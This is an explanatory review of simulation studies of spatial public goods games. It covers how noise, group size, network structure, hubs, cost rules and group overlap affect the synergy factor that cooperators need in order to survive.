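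Vukov and colleagues found that cooperators on random regular networks with four neighbours and virtually no triangles die out as the noise approaches zero. Takiguchi and Nemoto seem to contradict this. They simulated the one-group game on the same kind of network and found that cooperators survived from r = 2.5 when the noise was exactly zero. For r between 2.5 and 5 in their game, and b between 1 and 1.5 in Vukov and colleagues' game, the two games are equivalent in that a cooperator earns more than a neighbouring defector exactly when it has more cooperating neighbours.

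The likely explanation is that even very weak noise has a different effect from no noise. On a network with few short loops, a closed ring of cooperators can last indefinitely without noise, because each member has at least two cooperating neighbours and a defector beside the ring usually has only one. With any noise, a member of the ring eventually copies a defector by mistake, and defection then spreads along the ring from that point. Results for K = 0 should therefore not be used as results for low noise.

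Takiguchi and Nemoto calculated that on very large networks without loops, the range of r in which cooperators and defectors coexist shrinks to nothing when noise is high. The population then switches from defection to cooperation at r = G, whether players collect payoffs from one group or from all their groups.

Larger groups also make it harder to get rid of defectors. Szolnoki and colleagues found that the dominance threshold, divided by G, is slightly higher for groups of five than for pairs at almost any noise level. Takiguchi and Nemoto showed that in groups of five without noise, one small patch of defectors always remains when r is between 6.25 and 8.33, a range Szolnoki and colleagues had classed as full cooperation. The same happens in the one-group game above r = 5.

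### What "topology-independent" means

*Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2009) finds that the survival threshold responds to noise in the same way on each of these regular networks, provided that players form full groups and collect from all of them. "Topology independent" refers only to this response to noise. The r that cooperators need, and even the r/G, may still differ between networks.

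Flores and colleagues compared several lattices at equal noise (K = 0.1). At the same r/G within the range of coexistence, two-dimensional lattices with more neighbours had more cooperators. The square lattice with eight neighbours had the most, followed by the triangular lattice, and the honeycomb had the fewest. Lattices in three and four dimensions did not fit this order.

Cooperation also differs between lattices with the same group size. The square and kagome lattices both have groups of five, but at r = 4 and almost no noise, cooperators settled at 54 per cent of the population on the square lattice and only 22 per cent on the kagome lattice. One reason is that linked players share three pots on the kagome lattice instead of two. A cooperator's contributions therefore help a neighbouring defector more, and a lone cooperator earns more than its neighbours only above r = 12.5, compared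 with 8.33 on the square lattice.

Small clusters, however, can do better on the kagome lattice. A cooperator with three to five others around it died out less often there than on the square lattice, although clusters with six to twelve others died out less often on the square lattice. Cooperation also survived on the kagome lattice when it started with 10 per cent cooperators, which is too few on the square lattice. So the ranking of two networks can depend on the initial number of cooperators.

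### Groups of up to 445 players

Groups need not stop at a player's direct neighbours. Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, kept the square lattice but let each player host a larger patch of it, with 9, 45, 97, 185, 301 or as many as 445 members. A player in a population with groups of size G then belongs to G groups, one hosted by each member of its own patch. The usual expectation was that such large groups would make the lattice behave like a well-mixed population, since almost everyone nearby plays with everyone else. (Experiments in which groups of 40 or 100 people provided public goods more efficiently than groups of 4 or 10 were one reason to doubt it.)

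They also varied whom a player could copy: one of its four nearest neighbours, any member of the group it hosts, or any member of any group it belongs to. The lattices had 400 to 1,600 players on a side, and the runs lasted up to ten million full steps.

As groups grew, the survival threshold divided by G fell steeply and showed no sign of returning to the well-mixed value. It fell most when players copied only their nearest neighbours and least when they copied from all their groups. For groups of 301 with copying inside the hosted group, Szolnoki and Perc show a run at r/G = 0.24 in which cooperators die out. They describe it as almost as far from its threshold as a run with groups of five at 0.74, where the threshold is 0.75. This implies a threshold of roughly 0.25 for groups of 301.

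The synergy factor r must still be much higher in a large group. A normalized threshold (r divided by group size) of 0.25 in a group of 301 requires an r of about 75, twenty times the 3.74 that is enough in a group of five. Flores and colleagues likewise found that lattices with more neighbours need a higher r, and that the order reverses only after dividing r by group size.

Whether large groups favour cooperation therefore depends on what stays fixed as they grow. If each contributed unit produces a fixed total benefit, adding members makes cooperation harder because each member's share shrinks. If each member receives a fixed amount from every contribution, as with a radio broadcast, adding members makes cooperation easier, but the total benefit of each contribution also grows. At r/G = 0.25, one contributed unit produces 1.25 units of benefit in a group of five and about 75 in a group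 of 301.

### Why the border value grows with the square root of group size

A simple calculation shows why the absolute threshold can rise while the normalised one falls. Let each player host an m by m patch of players, with m odd, so that G = m². Cooperators fill the left half of the lattice and defectors the right half. A cooperator at the border compares itself with the defector directly opposite.

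The two players share most of their groups and receive the same income from those. Because the defector stands one column further to the right, each of them also belongs to m groups that the other does not. The cooperator's m extra groups reach exactly as far as the border, so they contain only cooperators and pay r each. The defector's m extra groups lie wholly on the other side and pay nothing. The cooperator therefore has mr more in income, but it has paid one unit into each of its m² groups. It earns more overall if

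mr > m², or r > m = √G

Dividing r > √G by G gives r/G > 1/√G. With groups of 9, 49 and 441, r must exceed 3, 7 and 21, while r/G need only exceed 0.33, 0.14 and 0.05. The patches in the simulations are mostly rounder than squares, but the rule is close even for the cross-shaped group of five, where it gives 2.24 and the exact value is 2.27.

At a fixed r, larger groups harm the cooperator at the border because its costs grow as m², while its income advantage grows only as m. At a fixed r/G, groups made up entirely of cooperators also yield more as they grow, so the income advantage grows as m³.

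A straight border is again the most favourable case. At a step, the last cooperator in the row and the defector next to it earn the same at r = G, whatever the group size. A lone cooperator among defectors out-earns its neighbours only if r exceeds G√G, which is 27 for groups of nine. Large groups therefore help cooperators against defectors across a straight border, but not against defectors beside them in the same row. For groups of 301, the straight-border value 1/√G is about 0.06, far below the simulated threshold of about 0.25 when players copy within the hosted group.

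On any finite lattice, the trend towards lower r/G must also reverse at some group size, because no synergy factor is high enough to sustain cooperators when one group contains the whole population. The largest groups that Szolnoki and Perc simulated held less than 0.3 per cent of the players, so their results do not reach the reversal.

### How far players interact and how far they copy

In the standard game on the square lattice, a player shares pots with twelve others but copies only four of them. *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* notes that most group models have this mismatch, whereas players in most pairwise models copy exactly those they play with. The mismatch grows with group size if the range of copying stays the same.

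Szolnoki and Perc attribute the success of large groups to this gap. They think cooperators benefit when players earn part of their income with people they cannot copy. Earlier work on games between pairs had reached the opposite conclusion, that cooperation declines as the two sets of neighbours overlap less.

They tested the idea by letting players collect only from the group they host. If players copied their nearest neighbours or members of that group, larger groups still lowered the normalised threshold. If players could copy anyone from any of their groups, the range of copying was wider than the range of play, and nobody earned income from players beyond the range of play. The threshold then fell at first and rose again as groups grew, so there was an optimal group size. Even for the largest groups, the threshold stayed below r = G and below 0.915G, its value for the smallest groups.

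In the one-group game with square groups, a cooperator at a straight border has m more cooperators in its group than the defector opposite. This gives the same condition, r > √G, so straight borders cannot explain the difference. The difference probably arises because long-range copying changes where new copies appear. When players copy only their neighbours, a new defector appears at the edge of a cluster and a new cooperator appears next to other cooperators. With long-range copying, defectors can appear deep inside a cluster, where they earn a great deal, and new cooperators can appear far from other cooperators.

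Szolnoki and Perc state that their main findings do not depend on the lattice, because large groups connect so many players that the details of the links hardly matter. This is plausible for groups much larger than a player's neighbourhood. But they report results only for the square lattice, and the kagome comparison shows that these details do matter in groups of five.

### How a few defectors can recover

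In large groups, cooperators can also spread at first and then die out, which does not happen in small groups. In runs that began with cooperators and defectors in separate areas, cooperators in groups of 301 at r/G = 0.24 first overran most of the defectors' territory. The remaining defectors then took over the whole lattice within about 400 full steps. Groups of 445 at r/G = 0.6, with copying from all groups, followed the same course when averaged over 50 runs. In groups of five at r/G = 0.7, the share of cooperators fell to zero without rising first.

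Previously, only cooperators were known to recover from near extinction in this way, after a mixed start had favoured defectors. In large groups the roles reverse because a defector's income depends so heavily on the number of other defectors. Deep inside a large area of defectors, every pot is empty and a defector earns nothing. Cooperators at the border earn far more, so the area shrinks. Once it is smaller than a single group, the remaining defectors draw on pots filled almost entirely by cooperators.

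For example, in square groups of 17 by 17 players (289 in total) at r/G = 0.24, a lone defector among cooperators receives only about 4 units less from the pots than the cooperator next to it, but keeps the 289 units that the cooperator contributes. At the noise level in these simulations, the cooperator copies the defector more than 99.99 per cent of the time when the two compare payoffs.

The advantage lasts until the defectors are numerous enough to empty their own pots. In a square patch of up to nine by nine, every defector at the edge still earns more than the cooperator facing it. From ten by ten upwards, it earns less. In groups of five at r = 4.5, by comparison, a patch of two by two is already too large. (The same limits apply to a block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, so large groups also require much larger clusters before cooperation can spread.)

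This limit would hold defectors back if they spread only in compact patches, but in both of these simulations players could copy others at a distance, so new defectors appeared scattered among the cooperators. Scattered defectors earn more than cooperators by nearly the full amount they save by not contributing, as they do in a random starting mixture. The cooperators' clusters then break up, and cooperators lose the advantage that had let them spread early on.

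Szolnoki and Perc conclude that this recovery is the main reason large groups cannot sustain cooperation at still lower synergy factors. It also makes short simulations unreliable, because a run that ended near the peak would wrongly suggest that cooperators had won.

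## Simulations on networks with highly connected players

Every player on a lattice or a random regular network takes part in the same number of games. In social networks, people rarely all have the same number of neighbours. Perc and colleagues note that in most mapped real networks, the share of members with k neighbours falls roughly as a power of k. Such networks are usually called "scale-free". Most players on them have only a few neighbours, while a few players, called hubs, have very many.

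Simulations of two-player games had shown that cooperators do better on such networks than on regular ones. *The public goods game on homogeneous and heterogeneous networks* (2007) found the same advantage in a public goods game where cooperators adjusted their contributions to the size of the pool. A year later, Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the standard game and found that the size of the advantage depends on whether cooperators with more neighbours contribute more in total. Marta Santos describes these simulations in full, with further tests, in a doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action in Structured Populations* (Santos, 2012).

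### Two ways of charging a cooperator

A player with k neighbours belongs to k + 1 groups. The 2008 simulations compared two rules for what a cooperator pays:

- **Cost per game:** it pays 1 into each pot, or k + 1 in total.
- **Split cost:** it pays 1 in total, divided equally among its pots, so each gets 1/(k + 1).

A cooperator with two neighbours pays 3 in total under the first rule and 1 under the second. A hub with 99 neighbours pays 100 under the first and 1 under the second. Santos considers the first rule, a cost per game, somewhat unrealistic because it gives hubs unlimited resources, and expects real situations to fall between the two rules.

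The populations had 1,000 players with four neighbours on average. The scale-free networks came from the Barabási–Albert model, which adds players one at a time and links each newcomer to two existing players, favouring those who already have many neighbours. About half the players end up with two neighbours. In one of these networks, 713 players had fewer than four neighbours, and only 17 had at least a third as many as the most connected player. The regular networks used for comparison, in which every player has four neighbours, were either random or rings that link each player to the two nearest players on either side.

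Each run began with cooperators in a random half of the places. In every round, all players added up their payoffs from all their groups, and each looked at one random neighbour. A player copied the neighbour only if the neighbour had earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. Nobody ever copied a poorer neighbour, so there was no imitation noise in that sense. After 100,000 rounds, the simulators averaged the fraction of cooperators over another 2,000, and they repeated this 100 times on each of ten networks. Cooperators survived from roughly these values of r/G, where G is the mean group size of 5:

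| Network | Cost per game | Split cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ring or random regular | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Scale-free | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The corresponding values of r are 3.5, 2.5 and 1.25. Perc and colleagues put the split-cost value at 0.3, which is still less than half the value for lattices. They add that cooperators can take over an uneven network completely at synergy factors too low for any cooperators to survive on a regular one.

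On regular networks the cost rule makes no difference. Under the split cost, every cooperator contributes a fifth as much to each pot, so all payoffs shrink by the same factor and their ranking stays the same.

The thresholds hardly changed between populations of 500 and 5,000. Santos also reports that the split-cost result holds under noisy pairwise comparison, when players update one at a time, and when they occasionally switch strategy at random. Adding links, however, weakens cooperation. On regular networks, 16 neighbours per player were enough to reduce the number of cooperators considerably, even at the same r/G, and cooperation also fell on scale-free networks.

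### Why a cooperating hub prospers

The mechanism is easiest to see on a star, where one hub is linked to five leaves that have no other links. The hub hosts a group of six and joins each leaf's group of two. Each leaf belongs to two groups, its own and the hub's.

Suppose the hub and four leaves cooperate and the fifth leaf defects. The hub and the defecting leaf receive equal shares of the hub's pot and of the defecting leaf's pot. The difference between their payoffs is therefore the hub's income from the other four pots minus what the hub contributes.

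With a cost per game, each of those four pots contains 2 units and gives the hub r. The hub contributes 6 in total, so it earns more than the defecting leaf if 4r > 6, or r > 1.5. With the split cost, the hub puts 1/6 into each pot and a cooperating leaf puts in 1/2. Each of the four pots then contains 2/3 and gives the hub r/3. The hub contributes 1 in total, so it earns more than the defecting leaf if 4r/3 > 1, or r > 0.75. Since r is above 1 in any public goods game, this condition always holds.

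The hub would still earn more by defecting if r is below 2.25. It earns more than the leaf because it collects from six pots, while the leaf collects from only two.

With fewer cooperating leaves, the hub needs a higher r:

| Cooperating leaves | Cost per game: hub out-earns a defecting leaf if r exceeds | Split cost: hub out-earns a defecting leaf if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.71 |
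| 2 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The cost rule doesn't matter when only the hub cooperates, because all payoffs then scale with its contributions, but it does matter once leaves cooperate too. Under the split cost, a leaf puts three times as much into a shared pot as the hub does, so the hub gains a lot from the leaves relative to what it contributes. The gap widens with the number of leaves. If 98 of a hub's 99 leaves cooperate, the hub earns more than the defecting leaf when r exceeds 1.02 under the cost per game and 0.04 under the split cost.

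A defecting hub also does well at first. When cooperators pay a cost in each game, the hub receives 2r/3 from each cooperating leaf, or 10r/3 from all five, while each leaf earns only 4r/3 − 2. The leaves therefore copy the hub. Each leaf that switches reduces the hub's income by 2r/3, and when all five have switched, the hub earns nothing. A cooperating hub also spreads its strategy, but it gains 2r/3 each time a leaf copies it.

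On an isolated star, this would leave everyone defecting. Cooperation can recover only if there is a second hub, and Santos analyzes two linked hubs, each with its own leaves. Suppose each hub has eight leaves and one hub is the only defector. Under either cost rule, the cooperating hub earns more than the defecting hub only if r is above 2.5. Once all the defecting hub's leaves have copied it, this threshold drops to 1.25 with a cost per game and to 0.42 with the split cost.

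The leaves usually switch before the other hub does, because they earn less and the probability of copying grows with the payoff difference. In simulations with r = 1.3, the split cost, and hubs with 18 and 8 leaves, the defecting hub first converted its own leaves, and then the cooperating hub converted it. Everyone ended up cooperating, whichever hub started as the defector.

The same sequence appeared on a whole network in a run with the split cost and r = 1.7. The hubs soon became cooperators and remained so. Players with fewer neighbours moved towards defection at first, but most later returned to cooperation. Hubs also have an influence out of proportion to their number. If each of a hub's 99 neighbours has one other neighbour, about 50 of them compare themselves with the hub in every round, while the hub compares itself with only one of them.

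*Impact of link deletions on public cooperation* tests the role of hubs by removing links from the best-connected players on scale-free networks. In most cases this reduces cooperation, as the mechanism predicts.

Hubs support cooperation, but the payoffs are very unequal. Santos found that payoffs on a scale-free network follow a power law under both cost rules, even when every player cooperates. On a regular network, full cooperation gives every player the same payoff.

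### What r/G means when groups differ in size

Dividing r by the mean group size gives the average return over all the places in all the groups, because a contributor's return in a group of G players is r/G, and the returns for the group's G places add up to r whatever its size. The mean group size on these networks is five, so if players filled the places at random, cooperators would earn more than defectors on average only when r is above 5, the same threshold as for groups of exactly five.

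But group sizes vary widely around the average. About half the groups on the Barabási–Albert networks have only three members, and in those a contributor gets back more than it puts in once r exceeds 3, which is an r/G of 0.6. So when r/G is between 0.6 and 1, some groups present no dilemma. In a group of 100 at the same r, a contributor gets back only a few per cent of what it puts in.

The two scale-free thresholds, 0.5 and 0.25, are below 0.6, so defecting is the better choice in every group at those values. Cooperators therefore cannot be surviving there because of small groups that already favor contributing. Santos makes this point about the split cost, where cooperators survive at r = 1.25 although the smallest group has three members. Results at higher r/G are harder to interpret because, at 0.8, the dilemma exists in every group on a ring but in only half the groups on a scale-free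 network.

### How much comes from the cost rule

Santos also varied which games count towards a player's payoff. The approximate survival thresholds on scale-free networks, again as r/G, were:

| Games that count | Cost per game | Split cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one a player hosts | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Only those its neighbours host | not reported | 0.3 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Scale-free networks have no advantage over regular ones when there is a cost per game and only the hosted game counts, so differences in group size alone are not enough. They gain an advantage when hubs also collect from their neighbours' games, which lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5. This reduction comes from the network combined with adding up payoffs. Splitting the cost lowers the threshold by a further 0.25, but only on uneven networks.

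The further gain comes partly from a change in what cooperation means. For example, suppose a hub with 99 neighbours is in a group with two players who each have two neighbours. If all three cooperate under the split cost, the hub contributes 0.01 and each of the others contributes 0.333. At r = 1.5, everyone receives 0.338 from the pot, so the hub gains 0.328 and each of the others gains 0.005. If the hub contributed nothing, it would gain 0.333, which is almost the same as it gains by cooperating.

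*Heterogeneous resource allocation can change social hierarchy in public goods games* (2016) draws attention to this feature of the split cost. A player can in effect cooperate in some games and defect in others, so it makes more sense to speak of cooperation in particular games than of cooperators. A threshold of 0.25 therefore shows that players with few neighbours keep contributing when they imitate hubs whose own contributions are tiny, not that hubs make large sacrifices at very low synergy factors.

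The cost per game is the fairer test of the claim that an uneven network by itself helps cooperators, because every cooperator then pays the same into every pot. With this cost, the network still helps cooperators, but less than with the split cost, lowering r from about 3.5 to 2.5. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020), a review, also describes the effect as significant with the split cost and reduced with a cost per game. Both figures assume that a player's groups are its own neighbourhood and those of its neighbours. *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* (2011) drops this assumption.

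### Links between hubs, and triangles

Networks with the same number of hubs can differ in how those hubs are connected, and this affects cooperation. *Effect of the degree correlation in public goods game on scale-free networks* (2009) shows that cooperation begins at a lower r when hubs connect mostly to players with few links, but suffers when players mostly have neighbours with similar numbers of links, so that hubs connect to hubs. The paper uses two linked stars to explain these results.

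A formula that Santos derives for a hub cooperating alone suggests why. Let the hub's own group have N members and each neighbour's group have n, with no links among the neighbours. The hub out-earns its neighbours if

r > nN/(N − 2)

For a hub with 99 neighbours whose groups have three members each, r must exceed 3.06. If the neighbours are also well connected, with groups of 20, r must exceed 20.4, because the hub shares its contributions with many more players. When every group has five members, the formula gives 25/3, the value for a lone cooperator on the square lattice. A hub surrounded by poorly connected players can therefore start to spread cooperation at less than half the r that a lone cooperator needs on the lattice.

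Triangles in the network also help cooperators. Santos compared Barabási–Albert networks, which have few triangles, with scale-free networks whose clustering coefficient is about 0.7. Cooperators took over the clustered networks sooner and at lower values of r, under both cost rules. Perc and colleagues report other work showing that clustering in scale-free networks also helps cooperators, and they attribute this to compact groups of cooperators, which form more easily and last longer. The star calculations don't capture this effect because the leaves of a star aren't linked to one another.

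Hubs can gain further influence from how players choose whom to copy. In simulations that Perc and colleagues review, players picked a neighbour to imitate with a probability that depended on the neighbour's degree. Cooperation was highest when this probability was directly proportional to degree.

### Contributions and shares that depend on degree

The two cost rules are special cases of a broader question, which is how much a well-connected player should contribute compared with a poorly connected one. *The evolutionary public goods game on scale-free networks with heterogeneous investment* (2010) gives a cooperator with k neighbours the investment

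N · k^β / (sum of k^β over all players)

where N is the number of players. The average is 1 for any β. With β = 1, a hub with 100 neighbours invests 50 times as much as a player with two, and with β = −1, it invests a fiftieth as much. Perc and colleagues summarise the work on such rules. Contributions that rise with degree strongly harm cooperation, and it does best when the players with the fewest links contribute the most.

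The star with four cooperating leaves gives the same ordering. If a leaf puts q times as much into each pot as the hub does, the hub out-earns the defecting leaf when

r > 3/(1 + q)

The cost per game has q = 1, which gives the earlier value of 1.5, and the split cost has q = 3, which gives 0.75. If the hub instead puts in three times as much as a leaf, r must exceed 2.25.

Unequal shares work in the opposite direction. Perc and colleagues report that cooperation thrives when the best-connected member of each group receives the largest share of the pot. Suppose that, on the same star, contributions are equal but each pot is divided in proportion to its members' degrees. The hub then gets five sixths of each leaf's pot and half of its own, so it earns more than the defecting leaf once r exceeds 0.64 instead of 1.5.

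This makes the cooperating leaves worse off. At r = 2, the hub earns 14, the defecting leaf earns 1.33, and each cooperating leaf loses 0.33. With equal shares, each cooperating leaf would earn 1.67. So a rule can spread cooperation by making hubs rich enough that others imitate them, even though the cooperators around them would be better off if nobody contributed.

### Adding payoffs up or averaging them

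In all these results, a player with more games can earn more. Averaging payoffs over a player's games instead removes the hubs' main advantage. On the star with four cooperating leaves, averaging triples the r that the hub needs to out-earn the defecting leaf, from 1.5 to 4.5 with a cost per game and from 0.75 to 2.25 with the split cost. The star's mean group size is 2.67, so the 4.5 needed with a cost per game is well above the benchmark for random groups.

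Santos defends adding up payoffs because some people interact more than others, and averaging would treat them all as equivalent. For two-player games, *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) notes that averaging removes most of the advantage that scale-free networks give cooperators. It also finds that adding links to the network reduces cooperation when payoffs are added up and raises it when they are averaged, so the difference between the two methods shrinks on denser networks.

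Recent theory for averaged payoffs even reverses the ranking of networks. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, study death-birth updating under weak selection. They describe it as the conventional view that, at the same mean degree, uneven networks have a higher critical synergy factor r* than even ones under this kind of updating. (Uneven networks can still favour cooperation at some r. Wang and Su show that stars do so in public goods games, though not in games between pairs.)

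Wang and colleagues then give each link a strength inversely proportional to the product of its two players' degrees, so links between hubs are weak and links between poorly connected players are strong. The strength determines how much players invest in each other's games, how much they receive from those games, and how often they copy each other. With these strengths, uneven networks support cooperation better than even ones. To see how general the benefit is, they compare weighted and unweighted links on 30,000 random networks and 13 real ones, including email, Facebook and collaboration networks.

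Charging players a fee for each game they join also weakens hubs, even if payoffs are added up. On a regular network, everyone pays the same total fee, so it changes nothing. On the star, the hub pays it six times and a leaf twice. With a fee of g per game, the hub's condition becomes r > 1.5 + g under the cost per game and r > 0.75 + 3g under the split cost. A fee of 0.5 raises these thresholds to 2 and 2.25, so the split cost loses its advantage.

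Two studies of the prisoner's dilemma support this. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* finds that heterogeneous networks lose their advantage for cooperation when participation is costly. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025) shows that the loss can be abrupt, with cooperation dropping from nearly the whole population to a much lower level as the cost of maintaining a link increases.

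### Hubs that copy poorer neighbours

In the 2008 simulations, a hub that earned more than its neighbours kept its strategy, because players never copied a neighbour who earned less. Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, relaxed this condition by making players partly conformist. The researchers kept the 1,000 players, the mean degree of four and the cost per game, tested whole-number values of r from 1 to 5, and ran each simulation for up to ten million rounds.

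Players still preferred to copy neighbours who earned more, but they were also more likely to adopt a strategy that was common among their neighbours, whatever it earned. Each player gave the two motives its own fixed weights.

Conformity helped cooperators on rings, had a negligible effect on small-world networks (rings with a few links rewired at random), and harmed cooperators on scale-free networks. The harm comes from the hubs. Suppose that 60 per cent of a cooperating hub's group defects and that the hub gives payoffs and conformity equal weight. It then picks a defector for comparison about 60 per cent of the time and copies it with probability 0.3, even if the defector earns far less. The hub would therefore switch to defection in nearly one round out of five, despite being the richest cooperator on the network.

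*Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026) departs from the standard rule in a different way, by letting players differ in how they update as well as in how many neighbours they have. Uneven networks can suppress cooperation if everyone updates in the same way. Cooperation in group games increases significantly when hubs take in more information from others and also give more weight to their own, and this can reverse the suppression. The study supports this with data on collaboration networks from GitHub, where programmers develop software together.

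## Simulations in which groups are defined separately from links

In the standard set-up every neighbourhood is a group, so a player with 100 neighbours hosts a group of 101. Real teams can stay small even when their members know many people. Gómez-Gardeñes, Romance and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale*, looked at 13,861 physicists and their 19,465 papers. The average physicist had 6.44 co-authors, and some had far more, but the average paper had only 2.76 authors. Treating each physicist and all their co-authors as one team would raise the average team size to 7.44 and create some very large teams that never existed.

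### What the links leave out

Perc and colleagues illustrate the problem with six people who work in four groups. If we link everyone who shares a group and then rebuild the groups from neighbourhoods, we get six groups, with 6, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 members. Four original groups that fit these numbers are:

- players 1, 2 and 6
- players 2, 3 and 6
- players 3, 4 and 6
- players 5 and 6

The average group grows from 2.75 members to 3.67. Player 5, who worked only with player 6, now shares a pot with everybody. Under the split cost, player 5 puts half a unit into its pot with player 6 instead of a whole unit, because it now seems to belong to two groups.

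The links don't determine the original groups, because different groupings can produce the same links. If player 6 left the group with players 2 and 3, every link would remain, since player 6 also works with each of them in other groups.

One remedy is a bipartite network, which has one kind of node for players and another for groups, and links each player to its groups. The other is a hypergraph, a network whose links can each join any number of players, so that each link represents one group. The two are mathematically equivalent, and both allow a player to belong to hundreds of groups of three. The modeller still has to decide whom each player can copy.

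### The co-authorship network

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues simulated the game on the physicists' network with each paper as a group, and again with groups rebuilt from neighbourhoods. Players could copy any of their co-authors in both versions, so only the groups differed. The simulations used three imitation rules: copy the highest-earning co-author, use pairwise comparison with a random one, or copy a co-author chosen in proportion to earnings. Under every rule, and with either a cost per game or the split cost, cooperation began at a lower r when the papers were the groups. With a cost per game, it began at an r between 1 and 2.

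With the split cost, cooperation could begin below r = 1, where the population as a whole gets poorer as cooperation spreads. As on scale-free networks, this happens because authors with few papers imitate hubs who contribute almost nothing to each of their papers.

In *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, Jorge Peña and Yannick Rochat offer a simpler explanation for the difference between the two versions. Rebuilding groups from neighbourhoods makes them larger, and cooperators need a higher r in larger groups. If players filled the places in the groups at random, cooperators would need an r above 7.44 with the rebuilt groups and above 2.76 with the papers as groups. The real groups would therefore have an advantage at the same r even without network reciprocity.

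Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues accept that group size plays a part, but reply that this is why the real groups matter, because the flattened network overstates the r that cooperation needs. The comparison supports that conclusion, but it does not show that the arrangement of real teams helps cooperators beyond keeping the groups small. To test that, Peña and Rochat propose comparing real two-type networks with randomised versions.

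### Hubs in small groups

On scale-free networks built in the standard way, hubs belong to many groups and also host very large ones. *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* separates these two features by simulating 5,000 players in groups that all have the same size, either 3, 4 or 5. Each new player forms a group by choosing partners at random or by favouring those who already belong to many groups. The second method produces hubs that belong to a great many small groups.

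Players followed the imitation rule from the 2008 scale-free simulations, copying only neighbours who earned more. With a cost per game, cooperation began at an r/G of about 0.5 both on networks with random partners and on networks with hubs. As r/G increased further, cooperation rose steeply to 100 per cent on the networks with random partners but only slowly on those with hubs, especially in groups of four and five. With the split cost, hubs still lowered the r/G at which cooperation began, from about 0.5 to 0.2. But at high r/G, the networks with random partners again had more cooperation in groups of four and five.

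Other imitation rules changed the comparison. When players copied others in proportion to their earnings, hubs made no difference under a cost per game and gave a smaller advantage under the split cost. When everyone copied their highest-earning partner, networks with random partners reached full cooperation sooner under both cost rules.

Peña and Rochat found that hubs did help when group size was fixed. They assigned 512 players to groups at random, with five members per group and five groups per player on average, and varied the two numbers separately:

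| What varies | Cooperators survive above an r/G of about |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 |
| Group size | 0.6 |
| Number of groups per player | 0.55 with a cost per game, 0.45 with the split cost |

They suggest that the disagreement may come from the networks used for comparison. Their even network put every player in exactly five groups, whereas choosing partners at random puts some players in more groups than others. The thresholds fit this explanation. With a cost per game, the networks with hubs have similar thresholds in the two studies (0.5 and 0.55), while the even networks differ more (0.5 and 0.7). A moderate spread in the number of groups per player may therefore bring most of the benefit, and extreme hubs may add little more.

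Variation in group size helps cooperators up to an r/G of about 0.85 and hinders them above that, so full cooperation requires an r/G above 1.2 instead of about 1. Cooperators gather in the small groups, where each contribution returns more to the contributor, and defectors gather in the large ones.

An average of, say, 50 per cent cooperation also means different things under the two kinds of variation. When only group size varies, cooperators and defectors mostly coexist in each run. When the number of groups per player varies, most runs end with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, depending largely on which strategy the hubs happen to start with.

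### Copying anyone in the group

In the standard set-up, players share pots with their neighbours' neighbours but cannot copy them. Peña and Rochat kept the standard groups and allowed players to copy anyone they shared a group with. This helped cooperators slightly on a ring where each player has two neighbours on either side. On scale-free networks, it hurt cooperators enough to cancel the advantage those networks otherwise give them.

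The ring result follows from the payoffs at a border. Suppose cooperators fill one side of the ring and defectors the other. The two players at the border share four of their five groups, so the cooperator earns more only if r is above 5. If the cooperator and the defector are two places apart, they share only three groups, and the cooperator earns more if r is above 25/9, or about 2.78. When players can copy others farther away, there are more comparisons between distant players, which favour the cooperator.

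On a star, the hub's group contains all the leaves, so the new rule lets leaves copy one another. A cooperating leaf and a defecting leaf receive the same amount from everyone else. With a cost per game, the cooperating leaf contributes 2 units and gets back r/2 more than the defecting leaf from the pot it shares only with the hub, so it earns more only if r is above 4. The condition is the same if the cost is split. When r is below 4, defection can spread from leaf to leaf even if the cooperating hub earns more than any leaf.

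Letting players copy anyone in their groups undermines cooperation between the hubs of two linked stars. In the 2008 model, a defecting hub converts its own leaves, loses income and then copies the cooperating hub. Under the wider copying rule, the defecting hub can also convert the other hub's leaves. Peña and Rochat show runs at r = 1.3 in which defectors go on to take over both stars. The damage was smaller when players preferred to copy people they met in small groups. This preference makes a hub's neighbours more likely to compare themselves with the hub than with one another.

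Peña and Rochat therefore attribute the original scale-free result mainly to the rule that players copy only their direct neighbours. The rule could be reasonable, since people may know little about what the other members of a large group earn.

Cooperation can also depend on whether players copy members of their own group or of other groups. Perc and colleagues describe a model in which each player belongs to a small group and to one containing the whole population, and splits its contribution between them. Cooperation does best when players often copy members of other small groups and rarely copy members of their own. Some small groups then end up with only cooperators. Rare copying within groups also protects cooperators who share a group with defectors.

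### Overlap between groups

Two groups overlap if they have members in common. To test whether overlap helps cooperators, Peña and Rochat compared four arrangements in which every group has five members and every player belongs to five groups. Each player then has 20 places to share with others, but the number of different people who fill them varies:

| Arrangement | Different co-players | Groups shared with each, on average |
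|---|---|---|
| Ring | 8 | 2.5 |
| Square lattice | 12 | 1.67 |
| Random regular network | 16 | 1.25 |
| Groups filled at random | 20 | 1 |

At any given r/G, arrangements with more overlap generally had at least as much cooperation as those with less. Peña and Rochat explain that overlap makes it easier for cooperators to find one another and reduces their contact with defectors.

Overlap does not help a cooperator who is alone. If each player belongs to q groups, and a lone cooperator shares s of them with a defector, the cooperator earns more than the defector only if

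r/G > q/(q − s)

When each player belongs to five groups, the right-hand side is 1.25 for two players who share one group, 1.67 for neighbours on the square lattice, who share two, and 5 for adjacent players on the ring, who share four. Overlap thus gives the defector more of what the cooperator contributes. It helps cooperators only when several of them belong to the same groups and repeatedly collect each other's contributions.

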